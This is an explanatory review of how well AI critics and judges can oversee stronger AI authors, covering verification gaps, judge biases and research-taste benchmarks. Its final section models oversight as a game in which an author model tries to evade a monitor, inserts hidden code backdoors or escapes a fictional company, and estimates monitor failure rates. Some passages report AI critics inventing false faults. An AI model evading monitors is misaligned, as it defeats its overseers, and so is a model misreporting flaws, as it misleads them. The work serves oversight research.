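A critic can judge work beyond its own ability if a simple procedure can check that work, as with some mathematics. Without such a procedure, AI critics tend to judge answers about as well as they can solve the same problems. Research judgment is the hardest case. In 2026, frontier models did little better than guessing when predicting which of two research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer.

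### Work that carries its own check

The hope that a weaker critic can oversee a stronger author rests largely on the claim that checking work is easier than producing it. Finding the two prime factors of a very large number can take months of computing, but anyone with a computer can check two proposed factors by multiplying them, without knowing how the author found them.

The Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open for decades, provided an example in 2026. It concerns polynomial maps, formulas that use only addition and multiplication to turn one point into another. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches space around each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first.

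To refute the Jacobian conjecture, an author needs a map with a constant determinant that sends two different points to the same point. Given the map and the two points, a critic only has to calculate the determinant and substitute the points into the formulas. A counterexample found with the AI model Fable showed that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao called the counterexample extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

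This check was short only because the conjecture was false. If it had been true, the author would have had to supply a proof, and a long proof can contain an error at any line. But if the author writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, a program can confirm that every step follows from the rules. Such a program is probably the clearest case of a critic that reliably judges work it could not have produced, since it has no method for finding such proofs itself.

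In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. About 45% came with computer-checkable proof code, according to *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) from the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A proof checker rejects a step with a wrong sign, but a reader can easily overlook one. Readers still have to check the roughly 400 manuscripts without proof code. Even with the code, someone has to confirm that the formal statement matches the paper's claim, but this is much less work than checking the proof.

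Most work has no equivalent of a proof checker. No program can confirm that a summary is fair or that an experiment is worth running, so a critic has to use its own understanding.

### Critics that solve the problem themselves

A critic that can't check an answer directly often solves the problem itself and compares the two answers. This works well if the critic's answer is right. If the critic's answer is wrong, it will probably reject correct work, as often happened on the hardest problems in the study by Zhou and colleagues. It may also accept work that contains the same mistake.

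*No Free Labels* (Krumdick et al., 2025) compared AI judges' verdicts with those of human experts on 1,200 answers written by language models. The questions came from an existing benchmark and a new set about business and finance. Without a reference answer, the judges agreed well with the experts only on questions the judges could answer correctly themselves. A judge could therefore agree well with the experts on average and still be unreliable on the questions where its user most needed help.

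This pattern alone doesn't prove that the judges failed because they didn't know the answer, since some questions may be hard both to answer and to grade. But when Krumdick and colleagues gave the judges correct answers written by people, most of the problem went away. With these references, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B agreed with the experts more closely than the much stronger GPT-4o did with references written by a model. The weak judge could evidently compare two answers but had lacked a correct one to compare with.

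Providing a reference answer is therefore an easy way to improve a weak judge, but only where somebody can already produce the right answer. It doesn't help a developer whose newest model is solving problems that nobody else can.

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeBench*, compared solving and judging more directly. They had GPT-4o answer difficult exam, logic, mathematics and programming questions several times, and kept those it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. This produced 350 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. As in the tests by Singh and colleagues, judges saw each pair in both orders and mostly had to be right both times to get credit. The judges also tried to solve the questions themselves.

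| Model | All questions: solved | All questions: judged correctly | Math: solved | Math: judged correctly | Coding: solved | Coding: judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55% | 57% | 59% | 75% | 74% | 60% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65% | 64% | 61% | 66% | 88% | 64% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40% | 47% | 38% | 64% | 64% | 26% |

Overall, the models judged about as well as they solved, and a fourth model, Llama-3.1-405B, showed the same pattern. This is a poor result for judging, because a judge would get a quarter of the pairs right by guessing, and a solver would get fewer. Guessing also affects the scores of 76–91% that the stronger models of Elasky and colleagues reached when checking answers. If those models had known the verdict in some cases and flipped a coin in the rest, they would have known it in 52–82% of cases, which is not clearly better than their solve rates of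 60–74%.

The judge's instructions may partly explain why judging and solving abilities were so close on JudgeBench. They required the judge to answer the question itself before comparing the two answers, which makes its verdict depend on its own solution. But without this step, GPT-4o got 51% of the pairs right instead of 57%.

The averages also combine subjects with very different results. All four models were better at judging mathematics than at solving it, and worse at judging programs than at writing them. Tan and colleagues conclude that errors in mathematics are generally easier to spot. A possible reason for the coding result is that a judge has to trace somebody else's program step by step, whereas an author can choose an approach it understands. A user can often check a program by running it on test cases, but these judges couldn't run anything.

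There were only 42 coding pairs, and all of these models are now old. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, correctly judged all the coding pairs and 81% of pairs overall. So the weakness in coding probably came from those models, not from a limit on judging in general.

In another test, Tan and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the answers instead of GPT-4o. Claude's score as a judge fell from 64% to 45%, while the three models that had written neither set lost 1 to 7 points. The new answer pairs came from questions Claude answered inconsistently, so this is further evidence that a model judges poorly on questions it has trouble solving.

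### The generation-verification gap

Researchers often use the term "generation-verification gap" for the advantage of checking work over producing it. *Mind the Gap* (Song et al., 2024) defines the term exactly, by comparing an author's answers before and after a critic has filtered them.

Let *J*(*f*) be the average true quality of the answers written by an author *f*, such as the share that are right. A critic *v* scores each answer *y* to a problem *x*, and a function *w* turns this score into a weight. Reweighting the author's answers gives a new distribution *f*ᵥ, in which the answers the critic prefers are more common:

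*f*ᵥ(*y* | *x*) ∝ *f*(*y* | *x*) · *w*(*v*(*x*, *y*))

The generation-verification gap is the resulting improvement in quality:

gap(*f*, *v*) = *J*(*f*ᵥ) − *J*(*f*)

When the same model is both author and critic, the gap measures how much the model could improve by filtering its own answers and training on the ones it keeps.

In the simplest case, the weight is 1 for an answer that the critic accepts and 0 for one that it rejects. Suppose we pool the answers to all the problems. With *g*, *a* and *d* as before and *P* for the share of all answers that the critic accepts, the gap becomes

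gap = *g*(1 − *g*)(*a* + *d* − 1) / *P*

The improvements of 21 points and 1 point calculated earlier for a weaker and a stronger author are gaps of this kind.

The formula doesn't contain the critic's solve rate. The gap is positive whenever *a* + *d* is greater than 1, meaning that the critic accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. A critic that could never solve the problems can therefore still improve the author's results. In this sense, a positive gap does not show that checking is easier than making. It shows only that the critic has some useful information about which answers are right. (A critic that does well at filtering may still be of little use as an adviser to a judge who can't follow its objections.)

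Song and colleagues found that the gap, when adjusted for how much room the author had to improve, grew with the amount of computing used to train the model. They found little or no gap when models checked their own answers to trivia questions. A model that doesn't know a date when writing an answer usually doesn't know it when checking the answer either.

Their results for Sudoku are more surprising. Anyone can check a completed Sudoku grid by looking for repeated numbers, which is much easier than filling it in, but only the largest models clearly benefited from checking their own solutions. Even when the work itself contains everything needed to check it, the critic has to be able to do the check reliably.

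### Where solving and criticizing come apart

Training can make a model much better at judging than its ability to solve problems would suggest. Tan and colleagues also tested reward models on pairs of GPT-4o's answers. The smallest, built on a 2-billion-parameter model, chose the right answer in 59% of the pairs, slightly more often than GPT-4o did. A model that small could hardly have written GPT-4o's correct answers to these questions.

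However, the comparison favors the reward models. They give each answer a fixed score, so their judgments can't change with the order of the answers, and random guessing would score 50%. Their 59% is only modestly better than that. On the coding pairs, four of the five reward models scored exactly 50%.

In *AUDIOPROCESSBENCH*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) had eleven models act as critics and find the wrong steps in reasoning about recordings of speech, music and other sounds. The 3,872 chains of reasoning came from six models that answered questions about the recordings. Two AI models first labeled each step as right or wrong. People then reviewed a sample of the cases where the two models agreed and all the disagreements that were clear enough to keep. About 41% of the steps were wrong.

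Models that were better at answering the questions were generally better critics too, with clear exceptions. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B was relatively good at answering, but its overall score as a critic was 42.1, not far above the 37.2 that guessing would get. Gemma-4-E4B was only moderately good at answering but scored 50.5 as a critic. The 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Omni scored 46.4, also higher than the 7-billion-parameter version.

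Some of this mismatch may come from how well the models use instructions. The critics in this comparison received worked examples of the task. Without them, Gemma-4-E4B's score fell to 38.1, below Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's 41.1. A model may be able to recognize an error but not understand the critic's task until it sees an example. Its score would then understate its skill as a critic, much as a vague prompt made Gemini 3.1 Pro look worse than it was at finding planted errors in research papers.

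Audio questions also show why checking an answer sometimes requires the same ability as producing it. Most of the wrong steps misreported whether a sound was present or what it was like. To find such an error, the critic has to hear the recording correctly, which the author failed to do. Better reasoning won't help a critic that mishears the same sound.

The two best open critics, Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Step-Audio-R1, were worse at judging their own reasoning than other models' reasoning. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model's work and its criticism can fail in the same way, which may explain the result. But these two were also among the better models at answering the questions, and critics generally find stronger models' errors harder to judge. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to check whether other critics struggled just as much with the same reasoning.

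### Research judgment

Deciding which research to pursue is a harder kind of judgment because there is no simple check or reference answer. A proposal's value may become clear only after months of work, and nobody may ever find out what the rejected alternative would have achieved. Researchers therefore usually test AI critics against expert opinion.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how often models agree with an expert about which of two AI safety research proposals is better. In August 2026, the best model agreed with the expert in 60% of 92 pairs. The paper estimates that other human researchers would agree with the expert 77% of the time.

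Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, based on questions that might have motivated real projects. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety rated the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers read each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

At first, when a researcher preferred one of two proposals for the same question, researchers from the other discussion pair agreed only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Agreement rose to 68% for scores that a researcher had revised after discussion and felt strongly confident about. Baig and colleagues kept only proposal pairs that one such researcher had scored at least two points apart, and used that researcher's preference as the correct answer. They also limited how often any proposal could appear.

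The 77% is an estimate because the two proposals in a pair often had different readers. Baig and colleagues scored each proposal using researchers who had not discussed it with the researcher whose preference counted, then checked which proposal scored higher. They could do this for only 85 pairs, so the true figure could easily be several percentage points higher or lower.

The models' scores are just as uncertain. On 92 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%. Of the 19 models tested, only Anthropic's Fable 5 scored slightly above this range, and with so many models, one might reach 60% by chance. But Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and from 46% to 58% when it had to score each proposal separately. These gains are some evidence of real skill, although both tests used the same pairs.

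Two biases help explain the models' poor results. Some models changed their estimates by up to 25 percentage points when the order of the proposals was reversed. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, even though they, like the researchers, had been told not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on pairs written for the same question, but there were only 18 such pairs.

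Examples of the researchers' preferences helped some models but not others. Judging by their explanations, the models often used the examples to work out which techniques a particular researcher liked. This might raise a model's score on the benchmark without improving its judgment of research.

Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang reran the benchmark in November 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026) reports that two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. A score below 50% can be bad luck on a benchmark this small. If it isn't, the model must be detecting real differences between the proposals and selecting for what the researchers disliked. Either way, the rerun gives no sign that research judgment improves automatically as models get better at mathematics and programming.

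Opus 4.6 wrote every proposal, yet it was among the models that could not reliably predict the researchers' preferences. So being able to produce a piece of work doesn't guarantee being able to judge it, as with Gemini 3.1 Pro and the errors it had planted. The test was somewhat unfair to Opus 4.6, because it had also helped filter the proposals. It had presumably discarded those it considered weak, leaving pairs it found hard to tell apart.

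The researchers also had some advantages, since they could discuss the proposals with a colleague and the models could not. More importantly, nobody knows whether the researchers were right. Baig and colleagues analyzed the recorded discussions and attributed 23% of the disagreements to different expectations about how AI systems or techniques would behave. Another 21% came from different views about how much importance, novelty and feasibility should count. Reading proposals more skillfully would not resolve either kind. But 17% arose because one researcher misread the proposal, which discussion can correct.

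Other benchmarks use the decisions of scientific institutions as the standard. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to a machine learning conference and labeled them with the reviewers' soundness scores. This gives many more examples than a panel of ten researchers could, but the labels include the reviewers' mistakes.

Models can learn to predict what journals will publish. *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested eleven frontier models on management research pitches of four quality levels, and they barely beat chance. Models trained on journals' publication decisions did better than both the frontier models and human experts. Frontier models may therefore seem to lack judgment partly because they lack experience of what a field accepts. But a model trained this way may also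 learn a journal's prejudices, such as a preference for positive results, and these would pass for good judgment on a test based on the same kind of decision.

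## What biases does a critic have when it is weaker than, equal to or stronger than the author?

A weaker critic tends to approve wrong work that looks convincing, and it may reject right work that differs from its own answer. A critic of similar ability or origin makes many of the same mistakes as the author, so it approves them. Whether a stronger critic invents faults, as such critics are reputed to do, seems to depend more on its instructions than on how much stronger it is than the author. Researchers have tested only some of these biases on authors of different strengths.

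### Weaker critics

Over-endorsement is the best-documented bias of weaker critics. Zhou and colleagues showed that it grows as the author gets stronger, and Elasky and colleagues' analysis of weak judges' mistakes suggests how it happens. In ARC grid puzzles, a solver must infer a rule from a few examples. In 89–100% of the cases where judges accepted a wrong solution, they had adopted the author's rule and rerun the author's worked examples without checking the rule against a held-out grid. In 35–70% of the wrong acceptances in competitive programming, the judge ran only test cases that the author or an advising critic had supplied.

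In every pairing, the advising critics also accepted wrong answers more often than they invented objections to right ones. In 85–100% of the cases where they accepted a wrong answer, they had adopted the author's framing of the problem without checking it.

A critic that can't follow an argument might also rely on superficial signs of quality, such as length, formatting or a confident tone. Weak judges are easier to sway this way. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested eight judges on 419 pairs of answers from a benchmark designed to mislead them. When the experimenters padded answers with harmless generic text, the smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, had a length bias of 0.547, compared with about 0.13 for four much stronger MiniMax models. Reversing the order of the two answers changed 32% of the smallest judge's verdicts and 12–15% of the MiniMax models'.

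All eight judges saw the same answers, so this experiment relates bias to the judge's strength, not to the gap. It doesn't show that a judge relies more on length when the author is stronger. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested judges on questions about images. With the image, question and answer held fixed, an ordinary plausible explanation shifted verdicts about as much as deliberate persuasion. Stronger authors probably write more plausible explanations for their wrong answers, which would make this bias grow with the gap, but this experiment didn't test that either.

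In the revision experiment by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, the same judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared revisions from a stronger and a weaker author. Both authors fixed more errors when a simulated user explained the problem. The judge preferred the weaker author's revisions made with an explanation to those made without one, by 51% to 34%. For the stronger author, it preferred the revisions made without an explanation, by 38% to 27%, and called the rest ties.

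This may be partly reasonable. The stronger author fixed most errors even without help, and when both revisions are correct, the judge can compare them only on qualities such as style and completeness. But it also means a judge's preferences decide more comparisons as authors improve, even if the judge is stronger than the author, as it was here.

### Judges that cannot credit a better answer

Some judges have the opposite problem and underrate stronger authors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used one model's answers to multiple-choice questions as the answer key for grading other models. Such a judge accepts an answer only if it would have given the same one. It therefore makes two kinds of mistake, which push the author's score in opposite directions:

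judged score − true score = (share of questions where both give the same wrong answer) − (share where the author is right and the judge is wrong)

Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and grades two authors. When the judge and an author are both wrong, assume they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time, which is the average that Kim and colleagues found on one of their sets of multiple-choice questions. The other figures are invented:

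| | Weaker author | Stronger author |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60 | 90 |
| Right answers the judge accepts | 58 | 78 |
| Right answers the judge rejects | 2 | 12 |
| Wrong answers the judge shares and accepts | 11 | 5 |
| Judged score | 69 | 83 |

The judge overrates the weaker author by nine points and underrates the stronger one by seven, so a 30-point difference shrinks to 14. Kim and colleagues found this pattern with real models, where each judge tended to inflate the scores of models less accurate than itself and deflate the scores of more accurate ones. This is one of the few biases whose direction researchers have shown to depend on the gap.

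However, these judges never saw the authors' reasoning. The critics in the study by Zhou and colleagues did, and they accepted close to 100% of the strongest authors' correct answers. A weak critic therefore seems to underrate a stronger author if it keeps its own answer, and to overrate the author if the author's explanation can change that answer.

AI critics also reject correct proofs and accept wrong ones in research mathematics. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes a system in which AI models write and criticize proofs for open problems. On one problem, the critic rejected the solution at every stage, although human referees later judged it correct, needing only minor revisions. On another, a critic accepted a wrong solution that relied on a technical claim that its references did not prove. Two cases are too few to show whether the critics failed because they were weaker than the author.

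### Critics that make the author's mistakes

A critic that shares the author's misconceptions will approve the resulting errors, whichever of the two is stronger. To measure how alike two models' mistakes are, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a statistic called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement). Simple agreement would be misleading, because two models that are each right 90% of the time agree on at least 81% of questions even if their errors are unrelated. CAPA therefore subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

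κ = (*c*ₒ − *c*ₑ) / (1 − *c*ₑ)

Here *c*ₒ is the observed agreement, calculated from the probabilities that the models give to each answer option. *c*ₑ is the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right on 64% of the questions and would choose the same wrong option on 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3, or 1.3%, so *c*ₑ is 65.3%. If their observed agreement is 80%, κ is 0.147/0.347, or about 0.42. κ is 0 when the models agree no more than independent ones would, and its maximum is 1.

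Goel and colleagues had nine judges assess answers by 39 models to 8,707 hard questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark covering 14 subjects. The models answered each question twice, once as multiple choice, to measure their accuracy and similarity, and once in free text, which the judges assessed without reference answers.

Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were similar to their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers by the smaller Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% against 41%.

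Much of the 0.84 correlation could reflect quality, because accurate models resemble accurate judges. When Goel and colleagues controlled for the authors' accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained significant for all nine judges. Similarity mattered more, relative to accuracy, for the smaller judges. The study can't prove that similarity causes the higher scores, because researchers don't yet know how to make a model less similar to the judge without also making it less capable.

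Goel and colleagues also found that models' errors become more alike as the models improve. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in its group. Similarity was higher in the more accurate groups, and question difficulty explained little of the trend. Kim and colleagues found the same trend with up to 349 models. On average, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on one set of questions, where chance would give 33%, and 42% on another, where chance would give 13%. More accurate pairs agreed more often, even when the models came from different companies.

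This makes it harder to choose between the gap account and the judge account, which disagree about whether a critic that improves together with the author will miss fewer errors. As the critic and author grow more similar, the critic will also make more of the author's remaining errors, which works against any improvement. These results come from multiple-choice tests of models from 2025 or earlier, so it is unclear how strong the trend is for current models on longer tasks.

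More recent work confirms that judges' errors are still correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. The usual formula for correlated measurements gives 10/(1 + 9 × 0.21), so the ten judges provide only as much information as 3.5 independent ones. In up to 28% of their comparisons between two systems, an apparently significant difference was no longer significant once they accounted for the shared errors. Better judges may not solve this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different kind of judging model, and their errors stayed correlated even with each vendor's more capable version.

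### Deserved and undeserved self-preference

A critic is closest to the author in capability when both are the same model. Models often rate their own answers above those of other models, and larger models do so more, but this is a bias only if their answers aren't better. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) separated bias from justified preference by using mathematics, knowledge and programming questions with known answers.

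Chen and colleagues had eleven models, ranging from 3 to 72 billion parameters, judge their own answers against those of seven other models. They then calculated two rates on the questions where exactly one of the two answers was right. Deserved self-preference is the share of verdicts in the judge's own favor that were correct. Undeserved self-preference is how often the judge chose its own answer when only the other model's answer was right.

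When Qwen2.5-72B compared its own answers to mathematics problems with a rival's, 97% of its verdicts in its own favor were correct. But when its own answer was wrong and the rival's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Both rates tended to be higher for more capable judges.

These figures are compatible because a strong model is rarely the one that is wrong. Suppose the judge is right in 96 of 100 such comparisons and its rival is right in the other 4. If the judge chooses its own answer all 96 times it is right and about 3 of the 4 times it is wrong, then 96 of its 99 verdicts in its own favor, or 97%, are correct. A developer who looked only at this figure would not notice that the judge misses about three-quarters of its own mistakes.

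Most of the bias has a simpler explanation than models recognizing and favoring their own work. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) reran this and three other experiments with a control. For each question the judge had answered wrongly, the study replaced the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer and measured how often the judge preferred it to the right one. Only the difference between this rate and the rate for the judge's own wrong answers counts as self-preference.

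In 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control. The judges mostly failed because they couldn't tell right from wrong on questions that they had got wrong themselves, whoever had written the answer. The table gives results for the knowledge questions:

| Judge | Chance of choosing its own wrong answer | Excess over another model's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
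| Llama-3.2-3B | 19% | −13 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 65% | 23 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54% | 3 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 62% | 19 points |

The remaining self-preference still tended to be larger in larger models. It was about 20 percentage points for the two largest judges in the table, although each estimate is based on fewer than 60 wrong answers. On the mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B had an excess of 20 points, based on only 20 wrong answers.

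Reasoning before giving a verdict may not reliably reduce a judge's self-preference. Chen and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned first. In the controlled experiment, reasoning helped some judges but seemed to increase self-preference in the Qwen models.

Using a judge other than the author would remove self-preference in the narrow sense, but most of the problem would remain if the new judge gets the same questions wrong as the author. The new judge may also favor the author for other reasons. For example, Kim and colleagues found that some judges greatly inflated the scores of models from their own company.

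### Stronger critics and false complaints

A critic that looks hard for flaws may report some that are trivial or don't exist. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a model called CriticGPT to review programs written by ChatGPT. Most of the training programs contained bugs that paid programmers had planted. CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than human reviewers, who typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. But it also reported far more nonexistent bugs and trivial problems than the reviewers did.

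Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the real bug, and models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones. McAleese and colleagues used this to build an adjustable critic. The system wrote 28 candidate critiques and scored each one for predicted quality, plus a bonus for every passage the critique criticized. A larger bonus selected longer critiques, which caught more bugs but also contained more false complaints. People who edited CriticGPT's critiques balanced catching bugs against avoiding false complaints better than the model could alone, largely because they deleted some of its comments.

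CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT answers that a person had rated flawless, most of which weren't programs. In 24% of the cases where it reported a problem, a second person agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In most of the other cases, the complaint was presumably minor or mistaken, or the second person missed a real problem.

CriticGPT was better at finding bugs than the human reviewers, but it wasn't clearly more capable than the author, ChatGPT, because both started from the same base model. The experiment therefore shows a trade-off between catching more bugs and raising fewer false alarms, not an effect of the critic being stronger than the author.

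Newer experiments suggest that a critic's instructions strongly affect how often it makes false complaints. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models over 700 programming tasks, each with a correct and a faulty program. The models had to judge, without running each program, whether it met the task description. They often rejected correct programs, and did so more often when the instructions also asked for an explanation and a corrected version, even though a model could skip both steps if it approved the program. Jin and Chen suggest that the more detailed instructions encourage excessive fault-finding. Lack of ability is unlikely to explain all the false complaints, because the tasks included many short exercises that the strongest of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, could presumably have solved.

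Even an old request can have this effect. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), an AI agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 had saved a note that a user wanted brutal criticism. When it later assessed a sound business argument, it claimed to find a flaw in all ten runs with such a note and in none of the ten without one. In one run, it dismissed a step as a straw man, though it otherwise praised that step.

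None of these experiments compared false complaints across different gaps between critic and author. Zhou and colleagues did compare a strong critic with a weak one, and GPT-4o rejected fewer of the strongest author's correct answers than Qwen2.5-7B did. When a critic only has to accept or reject an answer, a more capable critic seems to raise fewer false alarms. Open-ended reviews are different because a strong critic can always find something to improve and may present a matter of taste as an error.

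If the critic's verdicts train the author, the author could acquire the critic's biases. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may remove some human biases from training data but introduce new, consistent ones. They did not test this directly by training an author with and without CriticGPT's help, because that was too expensive. Goel and colleagues found that judges prefer models similar to themselves, which makes the concern more plausible. A judge with this bias would reward an author for becoming more like it, and training can magnify even a small bias. But Goel and colleagues measured scores given to finished models, not changes during training.

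### Error rates that depend on the author

A bias that affects all authors equally makes scores wrong but usually leaves the ranking unchanged. If the judge's error rates differ between authors, it can rank the worse author first. For example, in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro. The judges saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer.

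Gemma was the better author, with 76.6% right answers against Qwen's 71.8%. But one of the judges, Mistral Large, accepted only 74.6% of Gemma's right answers and 98.8% of Qwen's. It also accepted 65.2% of Gemma's wrong answers and 60.5% of Qwen's. For 1,000 answers by each author, these rates give:

| | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers written | 766 | 718 |
| Right answers accepted | 571 | 709 |
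| Wrong answers accepted | 153 | 171 |
| Judged score | 72% | 88% |

Gemma's true lead of about five points becomes a deficit of 16. Mistral Large actually gave Gemma 69.9% and Qwen 82.6%, a deficit of 13 points. These scores differ somewhat from the table because Fiedler estimated the error rates on a separate set of questions. The second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also put Qwen ahead, by 78.2% to 66.7%.

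Correcting the scores with the wrong error rates makes matters worse. Rearranging the earlier formula for the share of answers that a critic approves gives an estimate of the author's true accuracy:

*g* = (*P* + *d* − 1) / (*a* + *d* − 1)

A developer might measure *a* and *d* on Qwen's answers and reuse them for Gemma to save the cost of labeling more answers. With Mistral Large's scores, this gives an estimate of 58% for Qwen and 24% for Gemma, so the false deficit grows to 33 points. Using Gemma's own error rates avoids this mistake, but the judge is so poor at telling Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones that the resulting estimate could lie anywhere between 0% and 100%. (There is also a general limit to what statistical correction can achieve.)

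Fiedler did not test why the judges treated the two authors so differently. The judges may have had good reason to reject some of Gemma's right answers, because their instructions also required sufficient reasoning. Favoritism towards related models is an unlikely explanation, since Gemma 4 31B underrated a model from its own family. The capability gap doesn't explain the difference well either. The authors differed by only five points in accuracy, and the judges were harsher on the stronger author's right answers, whereas Zhou and colleagues found that critics accept more of a stronger author's right answers.

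A judge can be unreliable even when it compares two models accurately. On law questions, Gemma was right 33.4% of the time and Qwen 30.8%, but Mistral Large, acting as judge, scored them at 72.3% and 69.8%. The difference between its scores was almost exactly right only because it overrated both models by about 39 points.

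## How fast does oversight fail as the gap widens?

In one mathematical model, a critic's chance of stopping an author that tries to get past it drops to about 9% when the author is rated 400 Elo points higher and the game favors neither side. In another, which covers the evaluation of a whole AI model, the verdicts of a judge no more accurate than the AI model it judges can at best halve the number of ground-truth labels an evaluator needs.

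### Oversight as a game

Engels and colleagues treat oversight as a game between a critic (their "Guard") and an author that tries to evade it (their "Houdini"). They had many pairs of models play, then gave each model one rating as critic and another as author, choosing the ratings that best fit the results. For a critic rated *C* and an author rated *A*, the critic's chance of winning is

*p* = 1 / (1 + 10ˣ), where *x* = (*A* − *C*) / 400

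If the ratings are equal, *x* is 0 and the critic wins half the time. If the author is 400 points ahead, *x* is 1 and the critic's chance of winning is 1/11, or about 9%. At 800 points, that chance is 1/101, or about 1%. Each further 400 points divides the critic's odds by ten.

These ratings measure skill at one game, but a developer usually knows only how capable two models are in general. Engels and colleagues therefore estimate how skill at each game depends on general ability, which they measure with Chatbot Arena ratings. In an even game, a model's ratings as critic and as author would both equal its general rating, so a 400-point gap in general ability would give the weaker critic a 9% chance of winning, but real games may not be even.

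### Two plateaus

Engels and colleagues expect skill at a game to rise with general ability only between two plateaus. Below some minimum, a little more ability doesn't help: a toddler who can't make legal chess moves loses every game. Above some maximum, there is nothing left to learn: two perfect tic-tac-toe players always draw. With *g* for general ability, a model's rating in the game is

- *E*₁ if *g* is below *g*₁
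- *E*₁ + *α*(*g* − *g*₁) if *g* is between *g*₁ and *g*₂
- *E*₂ if *g* is above *g*₂

The slope *α* is the number of game points a model gains for each point of general ability.

One test of this shape used a counting game in which two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. Language models wrote programs to play it. Ratings were roughly flat among the weakest models, rose among mid-level ones, and leveled off among those that had found the best strategy.

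The upper plateau matters most for long-term forecasts. If the author's skill at evasion levels off 200 points above a fixed critic's rating, the critic will win 24% of the time, however capable the author becomes. If that skill kept rising in a straight line instead, the critic's chances would approach zero. The lower plateau matters for very weak critics, because replacing one with a slightly better model may not improve the chances of winning.

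Between the plateaus, the gap account is right if the critic's and author's slopes are equal, because only the difference in their general ability then matters. The judge account is right if the author's slope is zero, because only the critic's own ability then matters. When both models gain 100 points of general ability, the critic's lead changes by 100 times the difference between its slope and the author's, so the same gap can become safer or more dangerous as models improve.

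### Results from four games

Engels and colleagues fitted these curves to four games and then estimated how often the critic would succeed against an author 400 points above it in general ability:

| Game | The critic's task | Who gains more from general ability | Critic's success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one secretly hostile player in a group | Critic | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two models argue opposite sides | Critic | 51.7% |
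| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden flaw in a program | Author | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | Critic | 9.4% |

The estimate of 51.7% for Debate is much higher than the others, but it is barely better than chance, because a judge that guesses picks the right side half the time. The figure for Wargames is close to the 9% for an even game only by coincidence, since the two sides' slopes differ.

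All four percentages are extrapolations. The models' general ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, so no two models were 400 points apart. Engels and colleagues extended their fitted lines beyond this range and assumed no plateau. In a summary of the work, they add that success falls to almost zero at gaps of around 1,000 points, though in debate it can't fall far below 50%. If author models reach a plateau first, these forecasts are too pessimistic.

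The measured slopes are better evidence than the extrapolated percentages. In debates over questions that tempt people into common misconceptions, more capable debaters did no better, but more capable judges chose the right answer more often. Two other sets of questions gave similar results, and on a fourth, neither the debaters' ability nor the judges' made much difference. Within the tested range, these results suggest that oversight by debate depends more on the judge's ability than on the gap between judge and debater.

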